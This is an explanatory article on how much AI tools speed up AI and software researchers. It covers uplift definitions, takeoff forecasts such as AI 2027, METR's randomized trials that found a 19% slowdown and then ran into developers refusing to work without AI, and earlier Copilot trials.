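# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI researchers

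## What uplift means and what takeoff models need

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Their researchers have AI systems write code, find bugs and analyse results. If this speeds up the research, better models arrive sooner and help more in turn. Forecasters call the period in which this loop might take AI from automating programming to far outperforming people at every kind of mental work a "takeoff". How long a takeoff would last depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research.

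Published estimates differ widely. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's staff were informally putting their own gain at about twelvefold. The models improved a great deal in between, and self-reports have biases, but some of the gap exists because the two figures measure different things.

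### One researcher's week

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (which includes most of the coding), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI helps with some of these more than others.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 of them on coding, and AI makes her coding four times faster. Her *task speedup*, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, is 4 for coding and 1 for everything else. Coding now takes 5 hours and the rest still takes 20, so she finishes what used to be a week's work in 25 hours, or 62.5% of the time. If she fills the saved hours with the same mix of tasks, she gets 1.6 times as much done as before.

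That 1.6 is her *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises her total effective output, as if she did everything 1.6 times as fast. Uplift in general is the factor by which access to AI raises what a person or organisation gets done, and 1 means no effect. Cotra pictures a tenfold uplift as a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving every researcher nine colleagues would achieve much less, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

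Even if AI did her coding instantly, the other 20 hours of work would remain, so she could at most double her output. This limit holds only while she keeps doing the same kind of work to the same standard. People often use the same reasoning to argue that AI cannot speed up research very much, but Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, reject it as a general law. They give the example of an AI that does nothing for the half of the week spent carrying out experiments but is superb at choosing which ones to run. Progress could then more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. The worth of her output (her *value uplift*) can also rise by less than the hours suggest if she spends the time she saves on code that hardly matters.

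Any study that reports times can be converted to a speed factor in the same way that 62.5% of the time became a factor of 1.6, by dividing 1 by the new time as a share of the old. Programmers who take 19% longer need 1.19 times the old time, so they work at 1/1.19, or 0.84, times their former speed. A task that takes 18% less time needs 0.82 of the old time, which gives a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22. The factor rises faster as the savings grow, so 50% less time is a factor of 2, but 90% less time is a factor of 10. If a study reports the change in *time*, plus 19% is a slowdown and minus 18% is a gain, whereas if it reports the change in speed or output, a plus sign means a gain. Anyone who compares percentages from several studies without checking which change each one reports will get some of them backwards.

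### Why research speeds up by less than researchers do

Our researcher now has ideas ready for testing 1.6 times as fast, but a test in AI research usually means training a model, which takes chips, and faster coding doesn't give her more of them. The computing power researchers use to try out ideas is called *experiment compute*, as distinct from the power used for the company's main training run. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month in which most of the compute goes to the main run and the teams share the rest. Each team manages perhaps one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between to catch mistakes.

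Economists handle this sort of problem with a *production function*, a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. The most important property of such a formula is how easily one input can replace another, which is measured by the *elasticity of substitution*. A company short of one brand of chip can buy more of another, but drivers mostly cannot replace lorries, so a tenth driver adds nothing to a firm with nine lorries. When this elasticity is near zero, the scarcer input limits output and more of the other is wasted.

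Researchers and experiment compute fall somewhere between these cases, and forecasters disagree about where. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be no experiments worth running. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If everyone at the company has an uplift of 1.6 and compute stays the same, progress is about 1.3 times as fast (1.6 to the power 0.55). If labour and compute limited each other more strictly, the speedup would be closer to 1.

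This 1.3 is the *progress multiplier*, which measures how much faster AI software progress goes with AI's help than it would at the same moment without it. Software progress means capability gains from better algorithms, data and training methods rather than from more computing power.

Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Forecasters combine both sources of improvement in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from software. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, effective compute doubles even if training compute stays the same. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute had recently been rising about tenfold a year. When METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute worked on questions about a threefold acceleration of AI progress,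 they also defined the acceleration by growth in effective compute.

*Capabilities progress* is the overall rate at which new models improve, from software and training compute together. A common assumption is that each source contributes about half. Under that assumption, if AI makes software progress 1.3 times as fast and doesn't affect the contribution from training compute, capabilities progress is 1.15 times as fast.

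| Quantity | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | Time for one task without AI and with it | 4 for coding, 1 for the rest |
| Researcher uplift | A researcher's total effective output with AI and without it | 1.6 |
| Progress multiplier | Pace of software progress with AI's help and, at the same moment, without it | about 1.3 |
| Capabilities progress | Overall rate at which new models improve | about 1.15 times the rate without AI |

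So "four times faster" and "15% faster" can both be true of the same company in the same week. Applied in reverse, the steps make modest-looking numbers large. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) stresses that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

### The multiplier in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made the progress multiplier widely known. It is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In early 2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. This is a multiplier of 1.5, meaning that one week with AI brings as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it.

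They clarified that the multiplier covers everything, including the time experiments take to run, so it already accounts for the wait for chips. They also clarified that it is a relative speed. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has halved every year, and AI then brings a multiplier of 100. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only for a few weeks or months, because the AI would soon reach the diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have reached after five or ten years.

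| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | State of AI at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Coding assistants that need close management |
| January 2027 | 2, then 3 | Nearly as good as top experts at research engineering |
| March 2027 | 4 | Coding fully automated |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| August 2027 | 25 | AI dominates AI research |
| September 2027 | 50 | Each copy better at AI research than any human |

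These figures concern software only. Kokotajlo and colleagues take algorithms to be half of progress, and they translate the fourfold multiplier of March 2027 into overall progress of roughly double the normal speed. (Adding the two halves as above gives 2.5, so they rounded with a free hand.)

In the forecast behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland tie the multiplier to four milestones. They assign 5 to a superhuman coder, which does the coding in AI research as well as the best human but faster and more cheaply (the figure in the scenario's text is 4). They assign 25 to a superhuman AI researcher, 250 to an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, and 2,000 to a superintelligence that is far better than people at every cognitive task.

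For the first value, they suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up the writing of code about a hundredfold but hardly changes the rest of the research loop, so the company gains mainly by using its chips better. It can put all its compute into the most urgent project, because the code for the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It can also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer of them on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of a single AI share its blind spots, which multiplies the gain by 0.8 to 1. The product of these factors is about 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call a guess.

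For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from people who work 30 times faster and therefore have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own time. Extrapolating from informal polls, they estimate that this would reduce the pace to about 22%, and 30 times 0.22 is roughly 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. After a deduction for lack of diversity, they arrive at an overall multiplier of 26. One of the polls had six respondents, all AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used their judgement to adjust its result because work at the leading companies needs more compute. The later multipliers are informed opinion set out in steps, not measurements.

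Their group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast in December 2025 with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The group now calls the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". Its meaning is much the same, but the new model calculates it from components. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, up to the point where compute for experiments runs short. Automated "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, gets more out of each experiment. The earlier timelines model included only labour as an input to software progress. It also left out the fact that improvements tend to get harder to find, so a constant uplift of 2 would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency for ever.

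### How much a forecast depends on today's value

These corrections moved the forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later. The forecasters attribute about two of those years to estimating smaller effects from AI that cannot yet do all the coding, and about one more to limits on compute for experiments. Changes in how they modelled the early speed-up shifted their views more than any new data about AI did.

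Since August 2026, the present value of uplift has had an even more direct role. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to a method that starts from coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. The method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady interval. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so a leading company would reach that point in spring 2028.

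Changing only the starting value can move the projected date by more than two and a half years. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of what METR found in a later trial, as something like a lower bound. From there, the excess over 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, and the date slips to 2030. Starting instead from 4, the average Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey that April, the same arithmetic gives autumn 2027. All three starting values come from research published within a single year.

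The forecasts changed again in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and his colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, and they name METR's estimate as the largest reason.

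### A comparison nobody observes

All of these definitions contain the words "without AI", but no company provides the without-AI case for comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the comparison would require two versions of the leading company at the same moment, with one barred from using AI to speed up its algorithmic research and neither allowed to expand its computing power by much. The barred company could still experiment *on* AI systems, since it studies them. Its workforce would have to be the one it would have hired if AI had never automated anything, because a real company may have stopped recruiting once AI took over the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that these conditions are inelegant and invite better ones.

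A company's own past is the obvious substitute for the same moment without AI, but it can mislead in either direction. Progress may speed up because the company bought more chips or hired more people, with AI contributing little. Progress may also hold steady only because AI makes up for the easy improvements being gone, in which case the multiplier is above 1 even though the trend hasn't changed. Some published figures still use the past as their baseline. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI able to automate AI research would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, relative to progress in 2020–2024. That estimate is not directly comparable to the 25 from AI 2027, which is relative to the same moment without AI.

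Tests of what models can do don't fill this gap either. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and that it is unclear how much high scores translate into productivity once people have to fit the tools into real work. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts rely on the multiplier, later said that its figure for early 2025 had been too high and that uplift had reached that level only around the end of the year. It published AI 2027 before METR's slowdown result came out.

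## Randomly allowing or forbidding AI: the trial that found a slowdown

If a programmer finishes her AI-assisted tasks sooner than her other tasks, she may have used AI on the easy ones. Researchers can rule this out by randomly choosing the tasks on which she may use AI, which makes the two sets equally hard on average. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They told recruits they wanted to know when AI might speed up AI research enough to set off a feedback loop.

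### How the trial worked

All 16 developers worked on open-source software, meaning public code that anyone may propose changes to. Their projects included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers knew them well, having worked on them for five years and made 1,500 code changes on average. They earned $150 an hour for taking part.

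Each developer first listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on the task. The order matters because if developers had defined their tasks after the coin flip, they might have split AI-assisted work into smaller pieces and appeared to finish more of it.

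If the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. If it forbade AI, they could still use search engines but not generative AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They usually used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in February and March, when most of the work took place.

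Developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. When they were satisfied, they submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change that another developer typically reviews before it enters the project. They reported how long they had actively worked up to that point, and how long they then spent on changes the reviewer asked for. The trial measured the sum of these two times. A task was therefore finished only when the code met the project's standards, and the total included any time spent fixing careless work after review.

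### From times to a percentage

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. The average time was 34% longer for the tasks with AI allowed. Some of that gap was due to chance, because the coin flips had allowed AI on slightly harder tasks. Before the flips, the developers had forecast how long each task would take without AI, and their forecasts averaged 116 minutes for the tasks where AI was later allowed and 106 minutes for the others.

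To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β measures how allowing AI changed the time taken among tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, β represents a percentage change rather than a number of minutes, which suits tasks that range from a few minutes to several hours. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so including them can't bias the comparison, and it removes a lot of noise.

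The estimate of β is about 0.174, and e to the power 0.174 is 1.19. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. As a speed factor, this is 0.84 with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98. (To read β as a change in average time, one has to assume that times scatter around the prediction equally widely with and without AI.)

The developers timed themselves, but their reports closely match the screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on video length and 24% based on the developers' own figures. In 27 cases, nobody had reviewed the code by the end of the study, so the researchers filled in an average review time. When they made extreme assumptions about those cases instead, the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

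Sampling error is a bigger worry. The interval begins only just above zero, and it doesn't account for the luck of which 16 developers were recruited. When Becker and colleagues included this uncertainty by resampling developers and then tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The trial is good evidence against a large speed-up in this setting, but much weaker evidence that the true effect was a slowdown of about a fifth rather than close to zero.

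Estimates for individual developers are even weaker, because each completed only about 15 tasks. Twelve of the 16 developers were slower with AI and four were faster. The Decoder (2025) reports that one of the four, Quentin Anthony, cut his time by 38%. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, another participant reports being given an interval of −200% to 40% for their personal speed-up.

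### What the developers believed

Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. Their forecasts were further off, with the economists predicting a 39% reduction on average and the machine-learning experts 38%.

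A 20% reduction in time is a speed factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, so the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, even though they had just spent many hours using it. METR (2025) regarded this gap as a more robust finding than the slowdown and considered making it the headline. The interval for the measured effect comes close to zero but is far from the developers' estimate, and METR expected the gap to appear in more settings than the 19% slowdown would.

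The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take still correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. They could tell which tasks suited AI better than others, but not whether it saved them time overall. This casts doubt on surveys that ask researchers how much faster AI makes them.

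### Why AI cost them time

The slowdown is surprising because the developers were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help. An optional tool shouldn't slow down someone who wants to work fast and can tell what is slowing her down. One possible explanation is that developers wrongly believed AI was saving them time, which Becker and colleagues count among the likely causes. Another is that some developers accepted slower work because it was easier. Their comments on this were mixed, but 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

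In their revised paper, they examine 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They find evidence for five and against six, and reach no conclusion about the other ten. Besides overoptimism, the likely causes are the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have.

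Part of the evidence on familiarity comes from ratings developers gave before the coin flips. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had often done before and on tasks they could complete from memory. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved him three hours. People who already know what to write have less to gain, and they still have to explain it to the AI and check its output.

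Checking the AI's output took a lot of work. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the labelled recordings of tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than in tasks without AI, and a larger share idle.

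Domenic Denicola ran into most of these problems. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and he completed 19 tasks for the study on weekends in March and April 2025. Cursor's agent made mistakes even on tasks that seemed ideal for AI, which involved writing many similar tests. It did not follow the project's conventions, although the neighbouring folders were full of examples, and it invented new things to test instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported. Denicola kept checking its work and refining his instructions until it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong again and he had to start a new session. One such task took him 4 hours and 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour.

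On another task, he wanted Google's Gemini to implement part of a web standard. Gemini kept adding a numeric constant that the standard doesn't contain, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar constants. In a small new project these habits might not have mattered, but code that doesn't match the other million lines makes a project harder to maintain.

Denicola also found that AI made repetitive work more engaging, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, and at the time it felt faster. On the tasks without AI, he just wrote code he knew well. His overruns prove little, since nobody knows how long the same tests would have taken him by hand. He also misjudged tasks without AI, including one that took 6 minutes instead of 20 and another that took 90 instead of 60. But the overruns show how a tool can be pleasant to use and feel quick even when the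 work takes longer than expected.

Critics of the study often suggest that the developers were bad at using AI. Nearly all had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues leave open whether this contributed to the slowdown. Developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer then known to have more than 50 hours was roughly 25% faster with AI, which led some readers to think the skill takes longer to learn. After publication, however, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.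 Denicola had little experience with coding agents but doubts that this explains much, since he found them easy to learn. Anthony, according to The Decoder, blames habits more than skill, because the models often seem close to a solution and people keep trying for too long.

Other explanations have less support. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. Those who worked in similar editors under both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown. Neither do abandoned tasks, since developers who completed all their assigned tasks were 21% slower with AI. Each of these comparisons splits an already small sample, and the researchers warn against relying on any one of them.

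### Earlier trials found gains

Before this study, most experiments had found that AI makes programmers faster. In the best known, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers through Upwork in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. A random 45 of them got GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the user types. Everyone could see the twelve automatic tests that the server had to pass, and faster workers earned more, from $20 to $160. Among the 70 who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, or a speed factor of 2.26. The interval for the time saved was 21% to 89%.

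These freelancers underestimated the gain, estimating that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35% on average. The control group had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot and gave the same average answer, so the freelancers who used it may have been reporting a general impression of the tool rather than their own experience. METR's developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, but one cannot use that factor to correct self-reports elsewhere, since these freelancers erred in the other direction.

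Paradis, Grey and colleagues ran a more realistic version at Google in the summer of 2024 (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They gave 96 engineers the same task of adding a logging service to ten existing files that none of them had seen before. Half the engineers could use Google's own AI features for completing, adapting and generating code. That half took 96 minutes on average, and the rest took 114. After adjusting for seniority, hours of coding per day and how often the engineers used AI tools, those with AI took an estimated 21% less time, a speed factor of 1.27. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it narrowly includes no effect.

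Both studies set an artificial task. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) instead followed developers in their normal jobs at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023 the companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

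Many developers with access to Copilot never tried it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. A plain comparison of the two groups would therefore mostly measure people who weren't using Copilot. The usual remedy is to divide the difference in output by the difference in adoption. If access raised output by 10% on average, and only 40% of people took up the tool because of it, then the effect on those people was 25%. Cui and colleagues used a refined version of this method. It enlarges the noise along with the effect, so the estimates are imprecise. Pull requests rose by an estimated 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only the Microsoft result is statistically distinguishable from zero. Pooling 4,867 developers gives a gain of 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage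 points and an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. A second experiment at Accenture, which was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants, gave a very imprecise estimate of a 39% fall. Including it reduces the pooled gain to 21%.

| Trial | Participants | Work | What the researchers measured | Factor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server, 2022 | 95 freelancers | One small program, written almost from scratch | Time until all tests pass | 2.26 |
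| Three companies, 2022–2023 | 4,867 employees | Their normal jobs | Pull requests per week | 1.26 |
| Google, 2024 | 96 engineers | One set task in unfamiliar code | Time on the task | 1.27 |
| Open-source projects, 2025 | 16 experienced contributors | 246 of their own tasks in familiar code | Time until the code is ready to enter the project | 0.84 |

METR's developers had the strongest models of the four groups, so worse tools cannot explain the slowdown in the last row. Working in existing code isn't enough to explain it either, since Google's engineers also worked in existing code, and *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) reports that students adding features to an existing program took 34.9% less time with Copilot.

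Unlike the students and the Google engineers, METR's participants already knew the code. The others had to find their way around first, and AI can help with that. Knowing a particular body of code may matter more than years in the profession, which would also explain some findings about experience that seem to conflict. Peng et al. and Cui et al. both found larger gains for less experienced developers. At Google, senior engineers appeared to gain at least as much as junior ones, although the data were too noisy to show a difference. But the senior engineers there were as new to those ten files as everyone else.

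The studies also differ in when a task counts as finished. The freelancers' code had to pass twelve tests, and the Google engineers' task also ended when tests passed, but METR's developers had to satisfy a human reviewer with high standards. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents working alone on several of the same projects could often get the core of a task right but left out documentation, tests or the required style. The same tools might well have saved METR's developers time if their code had only needed to pass a set of tests.

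The company trials also differ in counting output. A developer who splits her work into smaller pull requests completes more of them without doing more work. Cui and colleagues argue that company norms keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, and at Microsoft reviewers approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, however, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. METR avoided the splitting problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Its developers could still do more within a task than they had planned, though, and they wrote somewhat longer code with AI.

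This explanation for why METR's trial found a slowdown while others found a speedup is plausible but unproven, because no trial has varied these conditions one at a time. Familiarity has the best support, because it also predicts which tasks within METR's trial had the largest slowdowns.

### From these tasks to AI research

The trial estimated how being allowed to use early-2025 AI tools changed the time that 16 experts needed for short coding tasks in projects they knew well. The estimate is a task speedup of 0.84. If it applied to the AI researcher from the previous section, who codes for 20 of her 40 hours, her coding would take 23.8 hours and her whole week's work 43.8. Her researcher uplift would then be 0.91. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, software progress at a company full of such researchers would be about 5% slower than without AI. Several of the assumptions behind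 this calculation are doubtful.

One of them is that code at an AI company resembles the code in the trial. Only 12 of the 191 tasks from projects the researchers name were in software specifically for building or running large language models (ten in GPT-NeoX and two in Hugging Face's Transformers library). More importantly, a script for a one-time experiment doesn't have to satisfy a strict reviewer or fit ten years of other people's work. A researcher trying out a new idea is also more likely to need an unfamiliar library or method. For both reasons, AI should help her more than it helped Denicola. The company's core training code, which many people depend on and where mistakes can waste expensive computing time, may be closer to the projects in the trial.

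The calculation also assumes that AI has no effect on the other 20 hours. The trial provides no evidence on this, because it left out even some of the developers' own programming work, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, and nobody in it had to choose which experiment to run or interpret the results. It also couldn't measure work that people take on only because AI makes it easy, since every task was listed before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

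Staff at AI companies may also use the tools differently. In the trial, developers typically had the models generate no more than a few thousand tokens (word fragments) at a time. Becker and colleagues point out that developers could instead run many attempts in parallel and have another model pick the best, or train a model on the project's own code. The study had Denicola working on one task at a time, but he thought the best hope for real gains was to give each task to a separate agent and review the results as they came in. That way, an agent stuck on a trivial error for half an hour wouldn't hold him up.

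Above all, the tools have changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and AI agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Becker and colleagues did not intend the 19% slowdown as a prediction about such systems, and they wrote at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. METR began a second trial in August 2025 to test this, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

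## When developers refuse to work without AI

The second trial, like the first, randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories (a repository holds one project's code). But in February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted this method to show how much AI was helping.

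### How the comparison broke down

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025. A growing share of developers told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and could choose the tasks. One participant in the first trial wanted to help but replied, "I really like using AI!"

Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

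These are *selection effects*, meaning that the people and tasks in the study differ from those left out. The random draw can't correct for them, because it only makes a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept a ban on AI. But METR concluded from interviews and surveys that the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

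More tasks dropped out after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandon tasks that turn out to be long, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

The recorded times also became less reliable. While an agent works on one task, its user often switches to another. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes, and comes back to check the result. She could record 10 minutes for the first task or an hour, and the apparent effect of AI depends heavily on which she chooses. With several agents running at once, she may not know how to divide her time among the tasks.

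Some developers also told METR that when they had agents, they chose different kinds of tasks or produced work that differed in code quality, documentation or the number of tests. Comparing how long tasks took doesn't account for either change.

### What the trial found

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
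| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. Returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent gain, which is the best sign in these data that the tools had become more useful. But the second figure excludes six of the original 16 developers, and the ten who returned may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

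The lower figure for new recruits is odd. Many of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI should help more if the first trial's slowdown came from large, mature code that its developers knew very well. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. It could also be that the keenest AI users among the new recruits held back more of their tasks, but there is no way to tell from the data.

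METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the trial's figures were probably a lower bound. It called them only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Developers in the first trial expected gains they didn't get, so the missing developers may also have expected too much. But AI slowed the first group down less on the tasks where they expected it to help more. If that still holds, AI would help more on the missing tasks than on those in the trial, and the trial understates the speedup, as METR thinks.

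### How a few missing tasks can hide a large gain

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take five hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, a saving of 4%. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours with AI. All ten take her 80 hours without AI and 42.4 hours with it, which is 47% less time and a speed factor of 1.89.

Now suppose she dreads doing the two big tasks by hand and doesn't submit them. The trial then includes only the eight ordinary tasks, and its result is a saving of 4%, or a factor of 1.04. METR took some comfort from the fact that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. In this example she withholds only a fifth of her tasks, but they account for half of the hours she would need without AI. (Even with all ten tasks, a regression like the one in the first trial would give a saving of 39% rather than 47%, because it averages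 percentage changes over tasks and gives long tasks no extra weight.)

But the factor of 1.89 may overstate what AI adds, because without AI she might never have started the two big tasks. If each is worth no more to her than an ordinary task, she could have spent the same 42.4 hours doing ordinary tasks by hand and finished about eight and a half. With AI she finishes ten, so her output is worth 1.18 times as much. Getting her to submit every task would correct the 1.04, but it wouldn't show whether 1.18 or 1.89 better describes her gain.

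METR released the trial's data, and an outside analyst used them to look for differences between tasks and developers. The analyst estimated that AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a model that let the effect of AI vary by developer, the largest estimated time saving for any developer was 25%.

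The analyst then made a rough correction for selection, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble the ones with high predicted savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained most. This gives a time saving of about 20%, or a speedup factor of 1.25. The analyst deliberately leaned towards large speedups, did not present the figure as a best guess, and gave no intervals. The analyst also chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation to find a threshold that would widen the gap between tasks.

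These results support the idea that developers can tell which tasks suit AI, but they don't set an upper limit on how much speedup the data misses. The correction assumes that the missing tasks and people resemble those in the data. If developers withheld every task they could do ten times faster with AI, the data would contain no tasks like those.

### Giving people AI instead of taking it away

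METR listed several ways to fix the design. Shorter and more intense experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade people to accept the ban. Another option is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part, and the estimates would be noisier.

Researchers can also recruit people who don't use coding agents yet and give some of them access. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial of this kind that began in March 2026. The researchers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group for six months. The scientists with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. The extra projects may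 still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to produce one, or they may not have been worth finishing.

Nobody had to give up AI in this trial, so it did not compare working with AI to working without it. In the control group, 25% used AI to clean data and 35% used it for analysis, compared with 34% and 42% of those who received Claude Code. The 14% effect came from a fairly small difference in how many people used AI for these tasks.

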